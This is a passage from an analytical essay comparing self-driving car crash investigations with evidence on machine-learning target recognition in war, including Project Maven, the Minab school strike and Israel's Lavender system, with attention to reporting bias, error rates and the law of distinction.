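| What did the person in charge do? | Video, phone records and steering data | Public accounts say the ground commander called in the attack |
| What did investigators conclude? | A full report, with supporting documents | The military rejected a survivor's claim and never released the results of a second review |

The Tempe record lacks confidence scores, but the Barisha accounts don't even establish whether the software identified the vehicle as a threat or simply drew attention to it.

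Official reviews of newer strikes may also remain secret. The Pentagon had not released its review of the 2026 strike at Minab, Iran, when journalists reported on it that September.

The Pentagon has also changed what it calls some of these accidents. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that two days after an American aircraft shot down an F-16, the chief Pentagon spokesman said the department would replace "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting" as its term for attacks by friendly units on American or allied forces.

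The definition covers the same kind of event, but in ordinary English the new phrase, "incorrect targeting", could also describe a strike on civilians. It suggests that the error was in choosing or identifying the target, yet the military used it for the F-16 before the investigation had finished. Researchers comparing accidents over time will have to search for both terms, and they should not count every case of "incorrect targeting" as a recognition failure.

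Armed forces have a good reason for some secrecy, because details of a detector's errors would help an enemy deceive it. That justifies withholding images and scores from a weapon in use, but it is a much weaker reason to hide whether software was involved.

### How the gaps bias the comparison

People easily mistake the best-documented failure for a typical one. Classification instability comes up often in discussions of self-driving cars partly because the NTSB published the labels the car gave Herzberg. If the San Antonio car's forward module had worked, it might have revealed changing labels, a steady wrong label or no detection at all. Less is therefore probably known about which perception failure is most common than the published cases suggest. They do not show whether unstable labels are more or less common than people think.

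What a machine records also affects who or what gets the blame. Suppose, with invented numbers, that perception errors are the main cause of 60 crashes and inattentive drivers the main cause of 40. If cars keep usable perception data in 20 per cent of crashes and usable attention data in 90 per cent, investigators can establish

60 × 0.2 = 12 perception errors and 40 × 0.9 = 36 cases of inattention.

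Inattention would account for three-quarters of the established causes, although it was the main cause of only 40 per cent of the crashes. The San Antonio crash could contribute to this kind of bias, because investigators had a detailed record of the driver's gaze but little data on the car's perception. The NTSB did list the system's inability to detect and respond to the stopped vehicle as a contributing factor, so investigators can still fault the software when data are missing. Public discussion of Tempe may instead be biased towards blaming the software, since the labels make its errors easy to describe.

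After a weapons accident, witnesses can usually recall what the crew did, but any software logs may stay classified, which would make human error look more important than it was. A military board that also has to consider discipline has a further reason to look for an individual at fault. Military inquiries do not always show this bias. The Tornado inquiry also faulted the Patriot's criteria, and the Gettysburg inquiry faulted training. The NTSB itself put the operator's inattention first in Tempe. The more important difference is that it also published detailed evidence about the software, so readers could reach a different judgement about the software's role.

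The focus on fatal car crashes draws attention to missed detections, even though possible false alarms were the largest group in Cummings's breakdown of self-driving crashes in California. The most famous road cases are therefore the least informative about false alarms, the error most likely to make a weapon kill the wrong person.

NHTSA's 2025 rules may strengthen this bias. If a self-driving car brakes for a shadow and the driver behind hits it, causing less than $1,000 of damage and no injury, the company usually does not have to report the crash. It also has no crash to report if the car brakes for a shadow and nobody hits it. NHTSA chose these limits to filter out many cases in which another vehicle hit a stationary self-driving car, and it considers such minor crashes less useful for finding defects. But a fall in reported rear-end collisions after June 2025 would not show that false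 alarms had become rarer.

The best-known cases are also mostly American, and the Tempe car was a prototype with a paid operator, so it does not represent all cars with learned perception. The few military cases that reach journalists do not represent all strikes either. Officials have reason to publicise successes, which makes target recognition look better than it is, while reporters and casualty researchers look for deaths, which makes it look worse. To tell which effect is larger, people outside the armed forces would need to know how many targets the software proposed and how many were wrong.

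### Does a better record make a case better evidence?

A detailed record makes investigators more confident about what caused an accident. It does not make a car any more like a weapon. The difference is easier to see if the strength of the evidence depends on two probabilities:

strength = P(investigators have the right cause) × P(the weapon shares that cause).

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that investigators are 95 per cent likely to be right about the cause of a road crash, but there is only a 30 per cent chance that a weapon shares that cause. The chance that both are true is 0.95 × 0.3 ≈ 0.29. For a poorly documented strike by a very similar weapon, the figures might be 40 and 90 per cent, or 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. The strike is then slightly better evidence, even though investigators are more likely to be wrong about its cause.

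More documentation could raise the figure for the crash only to 0.3, but the figure for the strike could rise to 0.9 if the military released enough data to establish what caused it. Researchers would therefore gain much more from one good strike log than from another year of work on the crash.

The formula doesn't account for the way a record can change people's estimate of how similar two systems are. Before the NTSB published its findings on the Tempe crash, nobody outside Uber could have known to ask whether a weapon's tracker discards an object's history when its label changes. A weapons engineer can now check for that fault. If the tracker keeps the history, the weapon lacks one of the causes of the crash, so the crash is weaker evidence about that weapon. Outsiders can rarely check this, so they have to guess how similar the systems are even when they know the road case very well.

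### What would reduce the bias

Cars could automatically collect some of the missing road evidence. The NTSB asked for better data recorders after the Williston crash and was still asking for them in March 2026. It recommended that NHTSA require new cars with driver assistance to notify the manufacturer of reportable crashes and to record alerts, faults and the status of their automated systems. To help investigators study perception, cars would also need to record what their sensors detected, which investigators lacked in San Antonio. With mileage reports as well, researchers could calculate rates.

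The Pentagon's 2022 action plan on civilian harm called for standard reporting and a shared system for managing the data, which could be a starting point for military reports. The civilian-harm reports could also state whether learned software helped find the target, which version it was, what label and score it gave, what the operator saw and how long the operator had to decide. The same form could cover attacks on friendly forces, regardless of what the Pentagon calls them.

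A useful military reporting system would also record near misses. NHTSA declined to collect these from carmakers because of the extra work, but a decision-support system could automatically log each target that an officer rejects and why. These logs would help show how often the software makes errors that kill nobody. They would omit errors that officers accept, so someone would also need to check a random sample of approved targets.

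Investigators with security clearance who do not answer to the commander responsible for the strike could examine the full logs without making them public, then publish the type of failure and the number of similar cases. They could withhold the images and scores that would help an enemy, and delay describing a weakness until engineers had corrected it. Outsiders would know less than they do about the Tempe crash, but they could at least learn whether the software had misidentified the target or a person had misused a correct detection.

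## What is known about learned target recognition in war

Reporters and casualty researchers have uncovered some of what armed forces have not disclosed about learned target recognition. This evidence requires no inference from cars to weapons, so it may have made the road cases unnecessary. Most of it concerns Project Maven and comes from Katrina Manson's 2026 book and the interviews she gave about the book. In nearly all of it, the software only pointed out possible targets, and people decided what to attack.

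### Maven's first detections

In December 2017 the Maven team took its software to Baledogle, an airfield in Somalia that housed American special forces, to detect objects in drone video. It worked badly. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson explained that the software assessed each frame separately. It might detect an object in one frame and miss it in the next, so the markings on the screen flickered. There were also far too many markings. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book, mentions that the software labelled clouds as flying school buses. The operators found the display distracting and, according to Kraus, disconnected the software. Uber's car in Tempe also labelled the scene afresh from moment to moment, but it kept detecting Elaine Herzberg while its label for her changed.

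A Maven contractor who understood drone analysis then joined the operators and helped them adjust the display, including decisions such as whether to mark a person with a box or a solid blob, which might hide a weapon on the person's shoulder. Later, during a live raid, the software detected someone hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen. Manson writes that this was when even doubters on the project began to change their minds. But according to Kraus, more than half of the software's detections were still wrong.

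Press reports at the time were much more favourable. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeated a claim that, within a week of the start of combat trials, the software was identifying people, vehicles and buildings with about 80 per cent accuracy. The two figures may both be right if they measure different things. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people are in view, and that the software detects 80 of them but also reports 100 bushes as people. It has found 80 per cent of the people, but the share of its reports that are correct is only

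80 / (80 + 100) ≈ 44%.

Most published figures for Maven give an "accuracy" without explaining which of these it is.

Some of the trouble began with the training data. Manson told The Wire China, a news magazine, that the team first asked volunteers from the armed services to label images. Their labels were inconsistent, and some volunteers became so frustrated that they wrote expletives on the images. Commercial firms then did the work with varying success. Unlike the Tornado shootdown, this is evidence that accurate training data is hard to get.

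Manson writes in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* that Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Project Maven, pushed minimally tested systems into live wars because he thought they could improve only there. Uber had also put unfinished software on public roads, with an operator to catch its mistakes. Unlike the people sharing the road with Uber's cars, the special forces in Somalia could protect themselves from a bad detector by unplugging it.

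### Accuracy in unfamiliar conditions

Maven's accuracy depended heavily on where people used it.

| Place or test | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|
| Afghanistan | About 70 per cent |
| Philippines | 30 per cent or lower |
| Ukraine in 2022, before retraining | 10 to 30 per cent |
| Pentagon figures published in 2024 | About 60 per cent overall, and below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility |
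| Human analysts, in the same Pentagon figures | 84 per cent |

People walked against dusty yellow ground in Afghanistan and thick green jungle in the Philippines. In Ukraine, Maven's software struggled with snow. It often failed to recognise tanks, and it could not tell an intact tank from one that had lost its turret, so it was little use for judging whether a strike had worked. The Maven team collected satellite images of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv and had its contractors retrain the software, and the scores began to recover.

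This is an example of distribution shift in war. The recovery after retraining is good evidence that unfamiliar scenes caused much of the drop in performance, though Manson reports no test comparing the old and new versions on the same images. Uber's engineers fixed their car's failure to detect open doors in much the same way. But the Maven team could photograph that Russian column only after the invasion began, and an army that needs accurate software on the first day of a war may not have suitable pictures.

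The US Air Force had a similar failure with an experimental program, which Major General Daniel Simpson disclosed in 2021. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first received data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly above. It was right only about 25 per cent of the time, while its own estimate was 90 per cent. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the test does not show which change reduced accuracy most.

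The false confidence is more worrying than the low accuracy. If an army let a weapon fire whenever the software was 90 per cent confident, it would expect 10 mistakes in every 100 shots, but with this program it would have made about 75. The new conditions had made high confidence scores nearly useless for setting such a threshold.

According to the same article, a carmaker can repair such a failure more easily because it can send cars out to film pedestrians and traffic lights from every angle, while pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles are scarce. Weapons developers can generate artificial pictures instead, but these help only if they look enough like real ones.

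Manson says the Maven team struggled for years to tell whether its software was better or worse than people, because it had no baseline for human performance. The last two rows of the table provide one. Their figures come from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which began testing Maven for targeting in 2020, and Air Force Times cites them from a 2024 Bloomberg report. The figures do not measure speed, which was the main reason for using the software. The review *Point, click, destroy* describes an analyst who took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view just before a planned drone strike. When the team later ran the same video through Maven, the software detected him in less than a second. That might have saved the shepherd's life in a faster operation, but the team chose the video because it had a shepherd in it, and the review does not mention how many other things the software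 mistook for people.

False alarms were certainly common elsewhere. Long after Maven's arrival in Ukraine, it still produced ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre. In an area ten kilometres by ten, that is 1,000. If the area also held 50 Russian vehicles, an invented number, and the software found them all, the share of correct detections would be

50 / (50 + 1,000) ≈ 5%.

Someone has to sort those detections before anything is attacked. Kraus quotes an officer who described agreeing with the algorithm in rapid succession, "Accept. Accept. Accept." This is closer than any Tesla crash to an officer approving proposed targets. But it is one officer's description, and it could reflect carelessness or a list from which colleagues had already removed the obvious mistakes.

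All these measurements predate 2025, and image recognition has improved a great deal since, so they are better evidence of which conditions cause errors than of a current system's error rate. The newer evidence is more limited. Manson said in 2026 that Maven could recognise a Chinese destroyer after its developers had collected an enormous number of pictures of Chinese vessels, but that its accuracy was still lower than anyone would want. On a boat with a single camera, even a drop of sea spray could interrupt the tracking, much as glare and dust seem to have interfered with Tesla's cameras.

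### A van near Barisha and a car in Iraq

On 26 October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most American surveillance was focused on the compound. According to Shabibi, Maven's software detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Their friend Barakat Ahmad Barakat lost his right arm and part of the use of his left hand.

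The detection was correct in that there was a van, but people dispute who was in it. The American public broadcaster NPR (2023) reports that General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded the operation, said days later that militants had headed to the scene and that the van had "displayed hostile intent". Barakat says the three of them were farm labourers driving home from work at an olive press, and that the shortest route to his village went through Barisha.

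NPR reporter Estrin describes how NPR sued for the confidential review behind the Pentagon's rejection of a claim that it had harmed civilians. A Pentagon document said that secondary explosions from the van indicated weapons on board. The news site Common Dreams says this was untrue.

A more accurate detector would not have protected these men. If the software had missed the van too, they might have driven on unharmed, although soldiers could have noticed it later and fired anyway. If Barakat's account is true, Barisha resembles the Vincennes accident more than the Tornado one, because people drew the wrong conclusion from a correct detection. It therefore adds almost nothing to what is known about recognition errors, but it does show that better detection can lead to attacks on more people when nobody can reliably judge who they are.

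A later strike in Iraq is even harder to use as evidence. In February 2024 the United States attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and the chief technology officer of US Central Command said that Maven's algorithms had helped to identify them. One strike on a parked car killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. The military accepted that it had killed him unintentionally. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) recounts that when reporters asked about AI, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that anyone had used it in the targeting, and then that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes the officer had described. Even if Maven did find the car, it may have identified it correctly, and al-Rawi may have died because nobody had seen him near the car or because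 someone had decided to accept the risk to bystanders.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

Individual cases are so poorly documented that researchers have looked for an effect in the totals. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) compares alleged American strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after Maven arrived there. The Intercept, an American news site, published the article in November 2026 in partnership with Airwars, which supplied the data. The first three rows below give the article's figures as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), and the last is calculated by division.

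| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Airwars counts strikes that American forces declared or probably carried out, and the civilian deaths that local sources reported. The count could therefore change if local reporters covered the strikes more or less closely. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* notes that much of the information from before 2019 came from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which had gathered it over nine years.

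Official figures are no more reliable. In early 2020, US Africa Command maintained that more than a decade of strikes and raids had caused two civilian casualties. But its internal documents, which The Intercept (2020) obtained, listed reports of at least 18 civilians killed or wounded in the first half of 2019 alone.

Most of the rise in deaths went with the rise in strikes. If each later strike had killed as many civilians on average as the earlier ones, there would have been

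153 × 25 / 64 ≈ 60 deaths.

Of the 54 additional deaths, 35 correspond to the larger number of strikes and 19 to a higher toll per strike. The change in how often strikes harmed civilians could also be due to chance. If the shares were 9 of 64 strikes and 31 of 153, and the strikes were independent, a gap at least that large would appear about 28 per cent of the time even if the underlying rate had not changed.

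Even a real change would have several possible causes. Shortly before Maven arrived, the Trump administration designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". It loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military came to rely more on private contractors. Any of these changes could have made strikes more frequent and deadlier without new software. The operators had also disconnected Maven for a time, so some of the strikes in the second column were probably carried out without it.

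Shabibi acknowledges these other factors, and also that the Pentagon so rarely discloses which strikes used AI that nobody can establish AI's role in a large enough sample. The article concludes more firmly that no evidence supports the claim that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures support this conclusion, since civilian harm per strike did not fall, but the same loosened rules could have hidden a real improvement in recognition.

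Maven could also have contributed to the deaths without misidentifying anything. It was meant to find more targets faster, and more strikes will usually kill more civilians even if the error rate stays the same. To separate the effect of more strikes from that of misidentification, researchers would have to compare strikes that used the software with strikes that did not, in the same months and under the same rules.

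### Drones that steer themselves to a target

People use Maven's output as advice, but some attack drones in Ukraine carry recognition software on board. Near the target, jamming often breaks the radio link between a drone and its pilot. With terminal guidance, the pilot selects an object on the screen, and software tracks it and steers the drone for the rest of the flight. The simplest software follows a patch of the image without identifying what it shows. Learned versions also recognise kinds of object, such as tanks, which helps them find the target again after losing it and could let them select a target without the pilot.

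If a pilot chose the target, the main risks are that the software loses it or drifts to something next to it. Software that chooses the target itself can also pick out a civilian vehicle from the start, which is the mistake that critics of autonomous weapons fear most.

Ihor Matviyuk, the director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets, because the rest are camouflaged. A manufacturer has little reason to understate its product's performance, so the estimate is fairly credible. But it counts captures rather than hits, and a drone that has captured a target can still miss. To use invented numbers, if the software captured 45 targets in 100 and two-thirds of those drones hit, the hit rate would be 30 per cent. The estimate also leaves out drones that captured the wrong thing.

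Aero Center and the other Ukrainian companies that spoke to the reporter leave the final decision to an operator, which Matviyuk said is to protect civilians. He still wants drones to do more on their own, and thinks automatic targeting works best in large offensives against targets that are not hidden.

Reliable figures for learned guidance in Russian drones are harder to find, as are documented cases in which either side's software chose the wrong object. The lack of documented cases does not mean such errors are rare. Investigators in Tempe had an intact car to examine, but a drone that explodes against the wrong lorry destroys its own camera and memory. If jamming had already cut the link, its pilot saw nothing of the last few seconds.

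The United States has been developing weapons that could search for and attack targets without a pilot. In Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Manson describes two of them, an aerial drone called Goalkeeper that ships can launch and an armed jet ski called Whiplash. She says automatic target recognition on such drones has not been successful, partly because the software was late and hard to fit to many kinds of drone, so poor perception does not fully explain the failure. Some planners told her they would accept more errors at sea, in areas that civilian ships had left, because those areas would contain mostly enemies. A weapon there could attack without identifying its target precisely, provided it did not mistake its own side's ships for the enemy's.

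### Can the road cases be retired?

The next table applies the four tests for an accident to this evidence. It compares the evidence with a future autonomous weapon that uses learned perception. It leaves out the strike on Minab, which early accounts blame on outdated intelligence, and Israel's Lavender system, which listed people by their apparent links to Hamas.

| Evidence | Shared cause | Task | Setting | Record |
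|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flicker in Somalia | Yes, if the weapon also labels each frame separately | Very close | War | Interviews, with no public logs |
| Lost accuracy in the Philippines and Ukraine | Likely wherever training pictures are missing | Very close | War in Ukraine | Interviews and rough scores |
| Air Force missile test | Likely after a change of sensor or angle | Very close | A test | A general's summary |
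| Barisha | No recognition error known | Detection only, since a person chose to attack | War | Disputed, with no public log |
| Ukrainian terminal guidance | Likely against camouflage | Close, though a pilot usually picks the target | War | One manufacturer's estimate |

The military evidence is much closer than the road cases to machine-learning weapons in task and setting, but the causes of failure are far less well documented. Some people will conclude that the road cases are no longer needed, because there are now examples of military software whose recognition flickered, failed in new surroundings or was confidently wrong. The objection that a street is not a battlefield doesn't apply to these examples. The military accuracy figures are rough, but they measure object recognition, whereas the famous crashes provide no rate and often reveal more about the driver than about the software.

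The analogues are worth keeping because nobody outside the armed forces can trace a single military recognition error from the sensor to the explosion. Manson's account of Somalia goes only as far as the screen, where an irritated operator could ignore the flickering detections or unplug the software. A weapon that attacks by itself would pass those detections straight to more software, which would have to determine whether they showed one lorry or several, where the lorry was heading and whether to fire. Uber's car also passed its detections to further software, and the Tempe timeline shows step by step how that software's handling of changing labels led to a collision.

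This argument for keeping the road cases is strong, but it mostly supports keeping one of them, Tempe. Investigators can also trace the Tornado accident step by step, so Tempe is unusual only among failures of learned perception. Almost no other failure of that kind can be traced this way. The Ford in San Antonio lost its record of what it had detected ahead, and the published accounts of the Tesla crashes do not separate learned perception from the rest of the software.

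The changing labels in the Tempe crash were so dangerous because of Uber's own rules, and a weapon's engineers may have written better ones. Tempe therefore cannot predict what a particular weapon will do, but it still provides a list of faults to look for, which no published military case yet does. Maven and the Air Force test are now better evidence that learned recognition fails in war, and of the conditions in which it tends to fail. A detailed public log of one strike in which a weapon acted on its own wrong label would probably replace Tempe as the source for the list of faults, too.

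## Recognising an object and knowing whether it may be attacked

Engineers could correct every fault that the Tempe timeline revealed and still build a weapon that attacks the wrong people. A car has to avoid a person whoever that person is, so its software mostly needs to detect people and predict their paths. Whoever uses a weapon also has to establish whether a person is a combatant or a civilian, whether a soldier is fighting or surrendering, and whether a building is a barracks or a school. A camera often can't show this, because the answer can depend on what someone intends, which organisation they belong to, or what people now use a building for.

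### The rule of distinction

International humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military ones, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objects. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of an American strike in Iran, an object is a military objective under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and attacking it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time", so an old classification is not enough. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target before attacking it, and if they doubt whether a school has a military use, they must presume that it does not. The United States has not joined the protocol, but lawyers widely regard these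 provisions as binding custom.

The protocol has similar rules for people. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities, and attackers must treat anyone whose status is in doubt as a civilian. Nobody may attack fighters who are prisoners, who clearly express an intention to surrender, or who are too badly wounded to defend themselves, as long as they do nothing hostile and do not try to escape.

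A better rifle detector would not solve the problem of knowing who may be attacked, because carrying a rifle is neither necessary nor sufficient to make someone a lawful target. Software can correctly detect a man and a gun, but farmers in many places carry guns to protect their animals, and carrying one is not in itself taking part in hostilities. If a farmer shoots at a patrol, soldiers may shoot back. Under guidance the ICRC published in 2009, someone whose continuing role in an armed group is to fight is a lawful target even when unarmed.

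An ambulance carrying fighters is even harder to judge. It keeps its protection if the fighters are wounded, because moving the wounded is its job. It can lose that protection if it is taking healthy fighters to the front, but attackers must normally give a warning first and, where appropriate, time to comply. A sensor that could count the armed men inside would still not show where they were going or why. Surrender and injury raise the same difficulty with individual soldiers, since a wounded soldier lying beside a rifle can look much like one taking aim.

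A military building that has been turned into a school keeps the same coordinates and may keep the same walls and roof. The change is sometimes easy to see from above, but only if someone checks.

### The strike on the school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a missile strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in the south of the country, during morning lessons. The building was once part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. A wall built between 2013 and 2016 separated it from the base, and by the time of the strike it had three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. According to Just Security, the principal moved pupils into a prayer room after the first missile and rang their parents, and the second missile hit that room.

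Counts of the dead vary. In March, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) gave at least 168, citing UN and Iranian officials, while Just Security gave at least 165. A UN fact-finding mission later counted 157, including 123 children (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*). Minab's prosecutor gave 156. The mission's figure is probably the best available, though in July the Associated Press reported that nobody had yet established a complete list of the dead or the number of missiles (95.5 WSB, 2026, *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*).

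The Pentagon has not released its review, so much of what the public knows about the cause comes from unnamed officials, notably through Bloomberg's September 2026 reporting, which other outlets have summarised.

| Claim | Evidence | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| The building was a working school | Satellite images, witnesses and the school's presence online | Established |
| An American missile hit it | Tomahawk fragments, and testimony by the head of US Central Command that the attack "correlated" with an American strike | Very likely, though the United States has not accepted responsibility |
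| The target record was years out of date | Officials who described the inquiries | Reported by several outlets |
| An analyst had noticed the change in 2019 | Officials who described the review | Reported |
| Some staff relied too much on Maven | Officials who described the review | Reported |
| Maven recommended the site | A Bloomberg report | Reported, with the role of AI still unresolved |
| An image classifier mistook the school for a military building | None | Not reported |

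The Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled the building a military target, and officers at Central Command reportedly drew up the coordinates from that label without checking it against newer images. CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese broadcaster's summary of American reports, says that commercial images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An analyst recorded the change a year later, but in a system that was not connected to the main target database. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck outdated intelligence.

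Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information about a target. Palantir, which supplies the system, told reporters that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence. If both accounts are accurate, those staff were relying on a check that nobody had agreed to provide.

Staff cuts may have mattered too. ProPublica reported that the Pentagon had dissolved its civilian-protection mission before the war. Errors are more likely to be missed when there are fewer specialists, but that does not show that any of those who left would have reviewed the target at Minab.

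Accounts of the software's part seem to conflict, but they could all be true if the software took a wrong label from the database and proposed the site as a target. Officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a preliminary assessment that the site had gone onto an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites the Bloomberg report that Maven recommended it. Just Security warns that software can give an old mistake "a false aura of analytical confidence" this way.

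Machine learning might even have prevented the strike, because a program that recognised a painted sports field could have given a reviewer a reason to stop. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explains that people normally review such targets in the last day or two before an attack and can send anything odd for computer-vision analysis. It is unclear whether anyone asked for that analysis here.

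A bad record can defeat perfect perception. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one military building in 1,000 passes to civilian use each year and nobody updates its record. After ten years, the share of wrong records is

1 − 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 1%.

A force that attacked 1,000 buildings with records of that age would hit about ten civilian ones, even if every missile landed where its operators intended. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 targets were struck with Maven's help in the first 24 hours of the war. Not all of them were buildings with old records, but a force that selects targets this fast needs to be able to check them equally fast.

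### Who had to check, and what changed

The UN mission concluded that the United States had aimed the missiles at the school building itself, and that they had not strayed from the base next door. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes the mission's finding that the failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence" and amounted to recklessness. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack.

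Just Security had argued earlier that a war-crimes prosecution was unlikely to succeed under the International Criminal Court's treaty, which generally requires intent and knowledge, because nobody in the chain appeared to have known that the building was a school. The two disagree about the state of mind the law requires, but both found fault with the checking. Just Security found it hard to reconcile records that were years out of date with a duty to do everything feasible to check, since the building did not move and ordinary satellite images showed its new use.

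Central Command has since changed its procedures, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which draws partly on Bloomberg. Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir reportedly made dozens of changes to the software, which can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Staff also use more public information and refresh planned targets before a strike. The software still cannot correct the authoritative databases, so an error that one analyst catches could mislead the next user unless someone corrects the record.

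These changes address the reported cause of the strike, but they also leave part of the judgement about status to software. An analyst who comes to rely on its flags may take the lack of a flag as evidence that a record is sound. Tesla drivers faced a similar problem when their cars did not warn them in time that glare or dust had impaired the cameras.

### Lavender's list of suspected militants

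Israel's Lavender system assessed people rather than buildings, according to six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served during the war in Gaza. The journalist Yuval Abraham reported their accounts in +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024. The officers said the software gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, and that at one point it had marked as many as 37,000 people.

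Developers had reportedly trained it on information about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group. It then looked for people with similar characteristics, such as sharing a messaging group with a known militant or often changing phones or addresses. Officers told Abraham that it sometimes picked out police and civil-defence workers, militants' relatives, and people who had the same name as a militant or used a phone that had once belonged to a militant.

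The error rate in Abraham's report is about 10 per cent. It came from a manual check of several hundred people on the list, after which the army reportedly let officers use the list routinely. If the rate held for all 37,000, about 3,700 of them were not militants. Among the roughly 2.2 million people in Gaza who were not militants, that is

3,700 / 2,200,000 ≈ 0.17%.

A classifier can therefore be right about more than 99.8 per cent of the people who should not be attacked and still list thousands of them as targets. The earlier example of a drone looking for tanks showed the same rare-target problem.

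The 10 per cent error rate may understate how often civilians were wrongly identified as lawful targets. The check reportedly measured affiliation with Hamas, which governed Gaza as well as fighting there, so a ministry clerk could be correctly identified as affiliated and still be a civilian. The checkers also relied on intelligence that could be wrong.

Officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. At that speed, one officer working eight hours a day could approve all 37,000 names in 26 days. Witnesses made the general point to Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

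The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It called the system in question a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must examine each target independently to establish that an attack would meet the requirements of international law. The claims about the error rate and the 20-second checks therefore rest on the officers' accounts, which are detailed but anonymous.

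### Which earlier accidents come closer?

The reported failure at Minab was in a record, and Lavender reportedly made wrong inferences about people. Neither problem depended on software failing to detect an object. The Tempe and Tesla crashes therefore offer little evidence about such failures, because a self-driving car has to avoid pedestrians whatever their affiliation.

The Vincennes accident comes closer, since its crew misidentified an aircraft even though accurate evidence was available on board. Correct information about the school also reportedly existed but did not reach the people who needed it. Both cases also involved deference. The captain of the Sides kept quiet because he assumed that the Vincennes crew knew better, and some Central Command staff seem to have assumed that Maven would detect what they had missed.

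But the captain of the Vincennes had less than five minutes to decide whether to fire on an approaching aircraft, while the school in Minab had been there for about a decade. The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 is a closer precedent. Just Security notes that American forces reportedly relied on an outdated map in that attack. Better maps and regular checks would have helped in both Minab and Belgrade, whether or not the targeting software used machine learning.

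### Patterns of behaviour in place of pixels

Those who defend the road cases as evidence can reply that a mistake about a target's status may also be a machine-learning classification error, made from phone records and contacts instead of images. Lavender is an example if the officers described it accurately. It learned from labelled people, and its users chose the score above which someone counted as a militant. One officer told Abraham that the training data had included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry, whom the officer did not regard as militants. If the officer was right, those employees were mislabelled, much as objects are in a badly prepared set of road images.

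Distribution shift could also affect a system that judges whether a person may be attacked. Frequent changes of address might help it pick out militants in peacetime, but once bombing has driven most families from their homes, civilians move often too. With a threshold that worked before the war, the system could then mark many more civilians as militants.

The reply refutes the view that machine learning matters only in perception, but it makes little use of the road cases. The lessons that the Tempe crash adds to the general theory of classifiers are mostly about tracking a moving object, such as the way Uber's software discarded a pedestrian's past positions. A system that scores people from their records may have no equivalent step. The closest equivalent to such scoring on the road is predicting behaviour, as when Cruise's robotaxi wrongly expected an oncoming car to turn.

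A car's engineers can watch a recording and find out within seconds whether the other driver turned, but those who test a status classifier often have only another intelligence judgement to compare it with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 per cent of the people whom analysts label as militants are civilians. A program that reproduced the analysts' labels perfectly would score 100 per cent when tested against them, although one in ten of the people it labelled as militants would be a civilian. To find that error, someone would have to establish independently who those people were, preferably before any attack.
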